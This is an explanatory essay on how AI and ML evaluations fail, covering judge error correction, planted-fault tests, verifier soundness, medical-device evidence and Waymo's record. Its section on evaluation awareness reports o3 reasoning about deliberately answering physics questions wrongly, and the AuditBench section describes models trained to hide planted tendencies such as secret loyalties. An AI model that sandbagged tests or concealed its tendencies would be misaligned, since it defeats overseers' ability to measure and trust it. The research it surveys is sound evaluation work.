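Suppose a chatbot may give harmful answers to at most 5% of requests, and a judge flags 60 of its 1,000 answers, or 6%. On answers that people have also graded, the judge detects 80% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. The corrected failure rate is (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 3.9%. If 39 of the 1,000 answers were harmful, the judge would flag about 31 of them and about 29 of the 961 harmless ones, for a total of 60. The chatbot therefore meets the 5% limit after correction, although its uncorrected rate was above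 it.

But the judge's error rates are estimates too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. If people graded 200 harmless and 100 harmful answers to measure the judge's error rates, the 95% interval for the chatbot's failure rate runs from near zero to a little over 7%, so the test does not show whether the chatbot meets the limit. About 70% of the variance comes from estimating the judge's 3% false alarm rate from only 200 harmless answers.

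In this case the judge isn't worth using. If people had graded a random 300 of the chatbot's own answers, the margin of error would have been about 2.2 points either way, compared with about 3.5 for the corrected judge. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge would have to classify about 97% of harmful answers and the same share of harmless ones correctly to beat human grading at a failure rate of 3.9%. Judges have a better chance when failures are common. But when Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, none was good enough to beat human grading alone. One of the seven was good enough on an easier benchmark.

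The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless answers are the same for the new system as for the answers that people graded, although the share of harmful answers can differ. The experiments with style show how this assumption can fail. Suppose a second chatbot has a true failure rate of 6% and writes in a narrative style, which lowers the judge's detection rate from 80% to 56%. The judge flags about 6.2% of its answers. An evaluator who still assumes 80% detection calculates a corrected rate of 4.1% and passes the chatbot.

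Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure with real models. On biology questions, one judge's detection rate minus its false alarm rate was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. These rates concern correct and incorrect answers, but the formula is the same. If the correction uses the same error rates for both models, it can favor the wrong one with high confidence, as happened in one of Fiedler's comparisons. Measuring the judge's error rates on answers from the system under test avoids this, but loses some of the savings from using a judge.

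Very low counts are also hard to interpret. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that wrongly flagged 3 of 94 cases (3.2%). The formula gives a negative number when the measured rate is below 3.2%, and the researchers replaced it with zero. Safety tests often produce rates that low, and a corrected rate of zero doesn't mean there were no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions, describes a judge that reported no failures in one batch but could detect only about a fifth of failure patterns. Nobody can tell the true failure rate from such a report without human grades.

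### Changing the grading rule or the metric

Conventional graders can also be too strict. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug that made one model's result on a set of software tasks 16% too low, and a benchmark whose narrow limits for numerical answers lowered another model's result by 17%. They also cite a study in which the grader was too lenient, at least for anyone who wants code they can use. Software project maintainers in that study would have rejected half of the solutions that passed a well-known programming benchmark.

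A different metric can change the result of a comparison even if every grade is right. On the 25 sound τ-bench tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo completed roughly the same share in all five runs. Kirgis and colleagues then looked at 13 tasks in which a simulated customer pressed for an exception to the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio, but an airline would want to know about a difference that large, and the share of completed tasks could not reveal it.

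### Models that notice a test

All these experiments assume that the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. A language model may behave differently if an artificial-looking task or an unrealistic request lets it recognize the test, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. An evaluator can measure this effect by keeping the task the same and changing only the details that suggest a test. If a model complied with 2 of 100 dangerous requests in their usual form and 10 of the same 100 when they appeared in realistic office work, the usual test would understate the failure rate fivefold. People would have to confirm that the realistic versions were equally dangerous, because otherwise the rewriting might have caused the difference.

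Logs give more direct evidence of what a model does with such signs. Kirgis and colleagues collect examples from other evaluators, including one in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions, so it should deliberately answer some incorrectly. In another run, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its score was unaffected and only the log showed that it had considered this. These individual cases show that models sometimes reason this way, but not how often.

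Finding no mention of a test in a model's log is weak evidence that the model didn't detect one. A model may not write down everything that affects its answer, and a developer could train it to stop mentioning tests without changing how it behaves in them. Beyer and colleagues cite 2024 work in which models deceptively adjusted their outputs when given a fictitious description of their situation, and suggest that researchers may have to study models' internal workings as well as their answers.

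An evaluator who reports how many runs mention a test should treat the number as a minimum, and say how much of the model's reasoning was available and how the search worked. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking an automated search against human labels and reporting how common the behaviour was in successful and failed runs. For rare and dangerous behaviour, they prefer too many false alarms to missed cases, since people can read the few runs that the search flags. Comparing the scores of runs that mention a test with those that don't can be suggestive, but the tasks that make a model suspicious may also be harder.

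### Which changes are defensible

A verdict should stay the same under a new method only if both methods test the same claim. In Eiras and colleagues' experiment, rewriting an answer as a story should not change the judge's verdict, because people gave the new version the same label. A new safety policy changes the claim, so a judge that still gives the old verdicts has failed. Removing a chatbot's system message, which contains its standing instructions, changes the system being tested. The evaluation is therefore not defective because Beyer and colleagues' attack succeeded 77% of the time with a system message and 47% without one.

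Other changes depend on what the certificate covers. If the maker will release the 8-bit model, a result for the 16-bit model is for a different product. Attacks with ten attempts and with 10,000 are both reasonable tests, but the first represents a casual user and the second a determined attacker, and the certificate should specify which one it covers. If the certificate covers French speakers, a test in French is required, because the safeguards could fail in French even when the average over all languages is good.

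Someone has to make these decisions before seeing the results. Otherwise a maker can dismiss any variation that its system fails, and a critic can keep trying variations until one produces a failure. The certifier could publish a list of acceptable wordings, settings and graders, then require a pass under every one. Like the stricter statistical rule, this protects the public but can reject adequate systems that are close to the limit. Averaging results over the list would reject fewer of them, but it could hide a set-up in which a system is unsafe.

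## Planted faults and errors in verification tools

An evaluation can give the same result under every reasonable change of method and still miss the failures it is meant to find. If a tester spends a week looking for images that make the obstacle detector fail and finds none, either the detector has no such weakness or the search was too weak to find it. To test the search, the tester can put a known fault into a copy of the detector and run the same search on it. If the search misses the planted fault, its failure to find anything in the original detector is only weak evidence that the detector is sound.

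### What 14 out of 20 implies

Suppose testers plant 20 faults in copies of the detector, for instance by making one copy unable to detect grey kerbstones, and the evaluation finds 14. The evaluation's measured detection rate is 70%, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 88%. If the same evaluation finds seven real faults in the original detector, and it also detects 70% of real faults, then the detector had about ten and the evaluation missed about three.

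If an evaluation that misses 30% of faults finds none, the result is good evidence against several faults but weak evidence against one. Three faults would all escape only about 3% of the time, if they escape independently. But an assessor who initially saw a 50% chance of one fault, and otherwise expected none, should still see a 23% chance after this result.

All of this assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If the evaluation detects real faults only half as often, the seven it found imply a total of 20. It would then have missed 13, and the assessor's 23% would become 39%. Planting more faults of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't test this assumption. The assumption may be wrong, because testers plant faults they can think of and already know how to look for.

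The testers also need some copies without faults, because an evaluation that flags every system would find all 20 planted faults and still be useless.

### Weak attacks on image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a network give the wrong answer. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) shows a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green changes a network's answer from a red traffic light to a green one. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences. To evaluate a defence, they run an attack, a program that searches for adversarial examples within a set distance of each test image. They report robust accuracy, the share of images the network still classifies correctly. A weak attack misses adversarial examples that exist, so it makes the defence look better than it is.

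Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a planted-fault test for the attacks used to evaluate adversarial defences. For each test image, they made some altered copies well inside the attack's distance limit and others exactly at it. They replaced only the last layer of the defended network, training the new one to put the original image and the inner copies in one class and the copies at the limit in another. Every image then had at least one adversarial example within the allowed distance. If the attack from the defence's original evaluation couldn't find one, it was too weak.

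Zimmermann and colleagues tested the attacks used in 13 published evaluations. An attack had to succeed on at least 95% of images to pass, and the attacks from 11 of the evaluations failed. One attack, whose code let part of the network change while it ran, succeeded on only 4%. When they fixed this error and ran the attack for longer, it succeeded on 100% of the images, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60% to at most 1%.

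The test caught real mistakes in 11 of the 13 evaluations. This doesn't show how common weak evaluations were, because all 13 concerned defences that stronger attacks could break. In one of the two cases the test missed, the attack tried to move the network away from its own answer rather than from the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test could not reveal this because the modified network makes no mistakes on the original images. In the other case, the test was too easy because random guessing found an adversarial example more than 75% of the time.

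The test can also be too hard. Four of the improved attacks failed it even though they had broken the defences they targeted. An attack's failure on the test also doesn't show whether the defence works.

Later evaluations had similar weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to the original evaluation of a new defence, whose attack succeeded on only 60% of images. Zhang and colleagues' own attack cut the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. But the first version of their report also had a bug, found by one of the defence's designers, that let the attack change images by ten times the permitted amount. They now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

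*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) changed one line of code in the defence Sabre and then attacked it with 100% success on CIFAR-10. Language models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) broke 12 defences, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations.

One response is to rank attack programs under identical conditions so that researchers can choose a good one, as Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) do in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. This helps, but an attack that ranks first in general may still be weak against an unusual defence, so it needs a planted-fault test on that defence. Robust accuracy is also an average, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a figure of 90% does not show which inputs are easiest to attack. The paper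 describes an audit that looks for those inputs.

### Mutation testing

Programmers have planted faults in ordinary software since the 1970s. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small change such as a minus sign in place of a plus. The tests "kill" a mutant if they show that its output differs from the original's. *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that some mutants survive because their change does not affect what the program does. The mutation score excludes these mutants and is the share of the rest that the tests kill.

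*TensorMutation* (2026) dates the first planted-fault tests for neural networks to 2018. A tester can alter the training data or program and then train a new network, or alter a trained network directly, for instance by switching off some neurons. Suppose a tester labels a tenth of the kerbstones in the detector's training data as road. If the new detector misses more kerbstones but still passes the 1,000-image test, the test probably contains too few kerbstones.

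Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, cite a finding that making mutants by altering trained networks takes about 150 times less time than training a network for each mutant. To check which kind is more like a real fault, they took real bugs from four public collections, made mutants of the corrected versions, and trained each version several times because training is partly random. Inputs that exposed a mutant made before training were significantly more likely to expose the matching real fault than inputs that exposed a mutant made after training. Mutants made after training are therefore a worse guide to whether a test would find real faults.

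Even the better mutants are based on a narrow set of faults. Ahmed and colleagues left out bugs that crash the program, and they cite a study in which only about 3% of the faults reported on two popular programming sites could be reproduced. The faults that nobody can reproduce may be the hardest for a test to find. These fault collections also record developers' mistakes, such as a badly chosen training setting, but a network can miss children in dark coats even if its developers made no such mistake.

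### Language models with planted behaviours

Some evaluators look for tendencies in language models that ordinary use may not reveal, such as a secret loyalty to one country. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested tools for finding such tendencies. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 planted behaviours that it did not admit to when asked. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour.

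With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool, which uses a second AI model to write many varied prompts, raised the success rate to 58.0%. A tool that alters the investigated model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%.

A tool with a lower average success rate can still be better at finding particular faults. Access to conversations collected by Petri, another auditing agent, slightly reduced the agent's overall success rate, to 30.9%. But with these conversations, the agent identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 using chat alone. For a planted concern with animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 to 37. An auditor might therefore do better to use both methods than only the one with the higher average.

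Success also depended heavily on the training method the team used to plant the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded about 85% of the time on half of the models, which implies about 31% on the other half. To apply the 58% figure to a natural tendency, a certifier would have to know which half the tendency resembles. The sixteen investigations of each model don't help with that, because they repeat the same 14 behaviours.

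The test is easier than a real audit in some ways, because the agent is told there is something to find and gets ten guesses. Every model in the collection has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a normal model.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent, which used them too little or couldn't separate the useful evidence from noise. A planted-fault test therefore has to cover the whole evaluation procedure, including whoever interprets the results.

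The planted faults themselves need checking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) examined 13 AuditBench models based on a smaller language model. Under criteria fixed in advance, a model qualified only if it showed its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven of the 13 qualified. If six of the 20 faults in the detector example had similarly failed to produce the intended behaviour, an evaluation that found 14 would have found all the working faults.

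Natural tendencies may be harder to find than planted ones. A planted behaviour comes from training aimed at one thing, and the tester can describe it in a sentence. A natural one may be weaker, appear only in rare combinations of circumstances, and be something no one has thought to look for. But the AuditBench team trained its models to resist questioning, which may make them harder to audit than a model with an accidental flaw. To settle this, researchers would need a collection of natural cases to compare with the planted ones, as Ahmed and colleagues had for programming faults.

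### Proofs that cover every input

Formal verification tries to prove that a network has a property for every input in a stated region, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use a tiny network as an illustration. It has two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, which can each be anything from −1 to 1, and it calculates

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

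z₃ = max(0, z₁ + 3z₂)

z₄ = max(0, −z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃

y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

To prove that *y₁* is never less than *y₂*, it is enough to track the possible range of each quantity. Both *z₁* and *z₂* must lie between 0 and 2, so *z₃* lies between 0 and 8 and *z₄* between 0 and 4. Hence *y₁* is at least 0 and *y₂* is at most 0, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

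The same method can't prove that *y₁* never exceeds 7, even though its highest possible value is 6. The ranges allow values up to 8 because they don't account for *z₁* and *z₂* being unable to both equal 2. A verifier, the program that carries out such proofs, is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. The range method is sound but incomplete. An incomplete verifier may leave a certifier without an answer, but an unsound one can lead the certifier to approve a dangerous system.

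### When the deployed network rounds differently

Most verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, while the deployed network rounds. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, but a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers gets 0. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built image classifiers that gave wrong answers when such a sum came out differently. One had 98% accuracy with 64-bit numbers and 0.1% with 32-bit numbers. All eight verifiers they tested missed both a fault that appeared only at a precision other than the verifier's own and a fault that depended on an unusual order of addition.

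These networks were sabotaged, and rounding would rarely do so much damage by accident, but it can invalidate a proof even without sabotage. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function used inside some networks. In theory its output never falls as its input rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used rounding errors to show that two verifiers were unsound.

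Running the verifier with more digits doesn't solve the problem, because the deployed network still rounds. Szász and colleagues suggest that a verifier could use the same precision, rounding rules and order of addition as the deployed system. That would require the deployed system to always add in the same order, and many servers don't. A certificate that relies on a proof should therefore specify the hardware and software the proof covers.

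### False proofs from well-known verifiers

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors, which are hard to notice if nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), a verifier called Marabou reported proofs for a whole set of problems. The proofs later turned out to be unsound, but no other entrant had been able to disprove any property in the set.

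In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted 206 counterexamples (inputs that violate the property being verified) in 26 small networks and made sure that common attacks did not find them. Any reported proof that the property holds in these cases is therefore false. The well-known verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all reported such proofs.

The error in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a software library that both used. Some networks have a layer that averages small patches of an image, and the library handled this layer correctly only when the patches fit together edge to edge. The developers have since fixed this. Because two verifiers that share a library can agree on a false proof, a certifier who wants a second opinion should check which components the verifiers share.

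The team also planted errors in the verifiers to see how large an error had to be for the problems to reveal it. In one experiment, they shrank the ranges that two verifiers calculated. On the four networks they tried, they had to shrink the ranges by between 26% and 50% before the first false proof appeared, so a verifier whose ranges were 10% too narrow would have passed.

SoundnessBench originally mixed in 260 ordinary problems so that developers could not assume that every property was false. The version in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) was publicly described as having a counterexample for every problem. That version still helps honest developers find bugs, but it gives a certifier weaker evidence, because a developer could prevent the verifier from ever reporting a proof on those problems.

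For most other problems, the competition relies on disagreement between verifiers to find errors. If one verifier reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample. If it violates the property, the proof is wrong, and the verifier that reported the proof loses 150 points, whereas a correct answer earns 10.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,135 incorrect results from eight of the 13 verifiers, including cases where a verifier reported a counterexample but didn't supply one. Agate, an unfinished project, produced 955 of them, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and had one incorrect result. Five verifiers had none, but that is weak evidence of soundness, because a false proof goes unnoticed unless another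 verifier finds a counterexample.

Rounding makes some disagreements between verifiers hard to settle. In earlier years, the competition's organisers allowed counterexamples a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could in principle both count as correct. From 2026, a counterexample that depends on tolerance in the network's output still earns full points, but it can't overturn another verifier's proof. This is a sensible compromise for a competition, but a certifier would have to find out which answer is right for the deployed system.

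### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check because anyone can run the network on it. To make proofs checkable too, some verifiers output the steps of each proof for a separate program, the proof checker. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), this works only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees.

Marabou's proofs can meet the first condition because they rely on Farkas' lemma. The lemma guarantees that if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of those inequalities gives an obvious contradiction. For example, a counterexample might need a number *x* with *x* ≤ 2 and *x* ≥ 3, which together imply that 3 ≤ 2. Finding the right combination can take a verifier a long time, but the checker only has to multiply, add and compare.

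The checker can also have errors. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic. Researchers therefore wrote another in Imandra, a language that let them prove the checker correct. According to *PICID* (2025), the Imandra checker is the only formally verified one for such proofs, and it can handle only small networks. *PICID* presents a verifier that writes its proofs in a standard format that existing checkers can read.

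Proofs can also be very long. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortened them by an average of 37% to 82%, depending on the test. Another approach is to prove that the verifier's code is correct, as *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does for one part of the verifier VeRAPAk. That part then doesn't need to be checked after every run, but the rest of the program could still be wrong.

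Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require proofs. This looks like the best remedy for certification, because a certifier could check the proof without trusting the company that ran the verifier. Requiring proofs would not help if the proof assumed the wrong arithmetic or covered a property that doesn't matter for safety.

### Tool qualification

Aircraft and car makers have rules for deciding how far to trust a software tool. The aviation standard DO-330 has five qualification levels, which depend on what an error in the tool could do and how critical the aircraft software is. A tool that writes code for the aircraft could insert a fault, so it can face the strictest requirements. A tool that only checks the code could miss a fault but not insert one, so it usually needs the lowest level, unless engineers use its results to skip other checks on highly critical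 software.

*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the software verifier of the same name, lists the evidence that DO-330 requires, including a document stating what the tool should do and its limits, a plan for verifying it, a process for reporting and fixing errors, and controls to ensure developers use the qualified version. Each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need to be qualified again. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework* (2021) adds that the tool's user is responsible for qualification, although the supplier can provide evidence, and that a qualification applies to one specific use.

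For road vehicles, Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires developers to assess whether an error in a software tool could introduce a safety-related fault or fail to detect one, and how likely someone is to prevent or notice that error.

| Could a tool error cause or hide a fault? | Confidence that someone would prevent or notice it | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | 1 | Not needed |
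| Yes | High | 1 | Not needed |
| Yes | Medium | 2 | Needed |
| Yes | Low | 3 | Needed, with the strictest recommendations |

The evidence may come from earlier use of the tool, an assessment of how its maker developed it, tests of the tool against its requirements, or proof that the maker followed a safety standard. For the most safety-critical functions, ISO 26262 favours the last two.

Parts of this scheme suit an AI judge well. For example, a judge might check whether a hospital's chatbot gives forbidden dosage advice. If the judge misses such advice, a dangerous chatbot could pass. If a nurse also reads every answer, the hospital can be confident of catching the judge's errors, and the judge may need no qualification. If nobody reads the answers, the judge belongs at level 3. Limiting each qualification to one use also makes sense, because a judge's error rates can change with the system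 it grades. Version control makes sense too, because a company that hosts the judge may update it without notice.

The requirements are harder to adapt to a model that judges answers. An error in a conventional tool is a departure from its specification, and programmers can usually find the cause and fix it. A judge model may miss 20% of harmful answers while working exactly as built, and retraining it to catch one kind may make it worse at catching others. A certifier could instead treat the judge as a measuring instrument and require a report of its error rates, the uncertainty in them and the range of answers they apply to.

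To measure those rates, testers could write 100 answers containing dangerous dosage advice and count how many the judge catches. A judge that catches 95 may still miss a larger share of the chatbot's own mistakes, because testers tend to write obvious examples. The chatbot's mistakes may be harder to spot, such as a misplaced decimal point or a passing remark in a long, friendly reply. Planted answers are good for finding a judge that doesn't work at all. To estimate how many of the chatbot's real mistakes the judge misses, people have to read a sample of the chatbot's real answers, including those the judge passed.

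## What happened to systems after approval

Real use can expose failures that no tester thought to plant. It is only a partial check on the evaluation before approval, because regulators keep systems that scored badly off the market, and nobody can see whether they would have done worse than the systems that scored well. If a regulator tests 100 systems, approves 60 and later finds five of those unsafe, it knows that at least five passes were wrong, but not how many of the 40 fails were wrong, because nobody used those systems.

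The records of approved systems also have gaps. A problem is recorded only if someone notices and reports it, and a device used in a thousand hospitals will generate more reports than one used in only three. Makers also update their software, hospitals buy new scanners and cities alter roads, so a later failure may be due mostly to changes made since the original test.

### What manufacturers tested before FDA clearance

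Most AI-enabled medical devices in the United States reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route doesn't require a prospective study, which follows new patients instead of using old records. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public documents for all 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. Makers reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%). Only 53 of those studies were identifiably prospective, and 12 of the 53 were randomised. Another 193 used past data, and the documents for the remaining 259 didn't give the design.

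*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read 1,227 of the FDA's decision summaries. The share that described prospective testing stayed near 10% from 1995 to 2025, while the share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%. The rise in multi-site testing is encouraging because a network tested at one hospital may depend on that hospital's scanner. But the summaries average 11 pages and full submissions often run to hundreds, so some makers may have done studies that the public can't see.

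Very few AI medical devices have evidence about how they affect patients' health, as opposed to how accurate they are. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) could link only 34 devices to registered trials, and only three to trials whose main measure was an outcome such as death or serious illness. The study took trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, so it probably missed some trials that makers or hospitals registered separately.

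### Recalls and missing validation

If clinical validation catches bad devices, we would expect more recalls of devices that lack it. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 devices against the FDA's recall database. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, and 109 of the recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty.

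*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later found a weaker link, using the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, typically about 15 months after approval.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
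| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Devices without a reported study had a raw recall rate about three times that of devices with one. After adjustment for other characteristics, the ratio fell to 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which is compatible with no difference. Hardware may explain part of the raw gap. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of software-only devices, and a study of a network's accuracy is unlikely to reveal hardware faults.

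Ren and colleagues may also have adjusted for too much, because they allowed for problems that users and manufacturers reported after approval. If poor validation leads to problems in use, and those problems lead to recalls, this adjustment hides part of the effect the researchers set out to measure. The true link could well lie between the two results, and neither study can show that validation itself prevented recalls.

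Recalls are also hard to interpret, because a careful manufacturer may recall a device that a careless one would leave in use. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports a recall rate of 5.8% for AI devices, lower than the rate for 510(k) devices without AI. This may be because AI devices are safer, or because a missed tumour is harder to trace to a device than a broken part is.

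Reports of individual problems are also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues found that devices with clinical testing drew their first problem report at less than half the rate of other devices, but they call this analysis exploratory because under-reporting may bias it. They also used a language model to classify 1,841 reports as describing a death, an injury or a malfunction, and its classification differed from the manufacturer's in 119 of them. People who compared the two classifications for a sample of these 119 preferred the model's in 88% of the cases where they had a preference. In one case, the manufacturer had recorded an injury although the patient had died after an MRI examination.

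### Accuracy before and after clinical use

Comparing a system's accuracy in validation with its accuracy in practice is more direct than counting recalls. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* pools studies of programs that look for bleeding in the brain, and makes this comparison for commercial systems. Their sensitivity, the share of bleeds they found, was 7.7 percentage points lower in clinical use than in validation, a relative drop of 8.1%. Those two figures imply that sensitivity fell from about 95% to 87%, so the share of bleeds missed rose from about 5% to 13%. For bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer covering, sensitivity fell by 13.4 points.

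Some of this gap may come from differences between the studies' patients rather than from over-optimistic validation. *AI-Based CXR First Reading* describes a closer comparison, in which a commercial chest X-ray program did worse on new patients than on a local test set. The paper attributes the drop partly to findings that experts considered too minor to matter. The clinic also sent the program images that a curated test set would leave out, such as side views of the chest when the program expected frontal views.

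### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

A randomised trial makes the groups of patients comparable. Before the best-known trial in breast screening reported its results, researchers had estimated the benefit of AI from old scans. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran a program on the previous scans of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. Two radiologists checked whether the program had marked the right place. This method can show that the program would have flagged a cancer, but not that a busy radiologist would have acted on the flag.

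*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, an AI program marked suspicious areas and sorted scans to be read by one or two radiologists.

| | With AI | Without AI |
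|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first difference is statistically significant. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Its purpose was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which it narrowly did. The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. By a standard approximation, two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past 20%, and the trial would not have ruled out that increase.

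The trial also shows why an increase in cancers found is a poor measure of how many fewer are missed. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard screening found 5.0. That is 1.4 more per 1,000, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have been discovered before the next screening. Finding them early may still have helped. The European panel thinks it did, because most were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But a retrospective test that only counts detected cancers would credit the program equally for each one.

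Such tests can also suggest a much larger benefit than the trial found. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study, the version of the program used in the trial gave its highest risk score to 45% of interval cancers. If all of those cancers had been diagnosed earlier, interval cancers would have fallen by 45%, which is outside the trial's confidence interval. The two studies covered different women, so the comparison isn't strict, but it suggests that many of the high scores would not have changed the radiologist's decision.

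That study also compared the trial's version, 1.7, with the newer 2.1. Version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but did no better on interval cancers. The trial enrolled its first women in 2021 and published these results in 2026, so a hospital that buys the program now may get a version that no randomised trial has tested.

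### Waymo's crash record and the freeway suspension

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has a much longer record than any test could provide. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's calculation that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That would be roughly 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic implies that deaths are too rare to compare with confidence at this mileage, but there are enough injuries for a meaningful comparison.

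Outside researchers got a similar result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared federal crash reports on driverless cars with police records of human crashes. Carrier Management (2026) reports that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and 68% fewer crashes overall. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn that the comparison is difficult because driverless and human crashes are reported under different rules.

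In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that a separate incident on another freeway had involved highway patrol vehicles. The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

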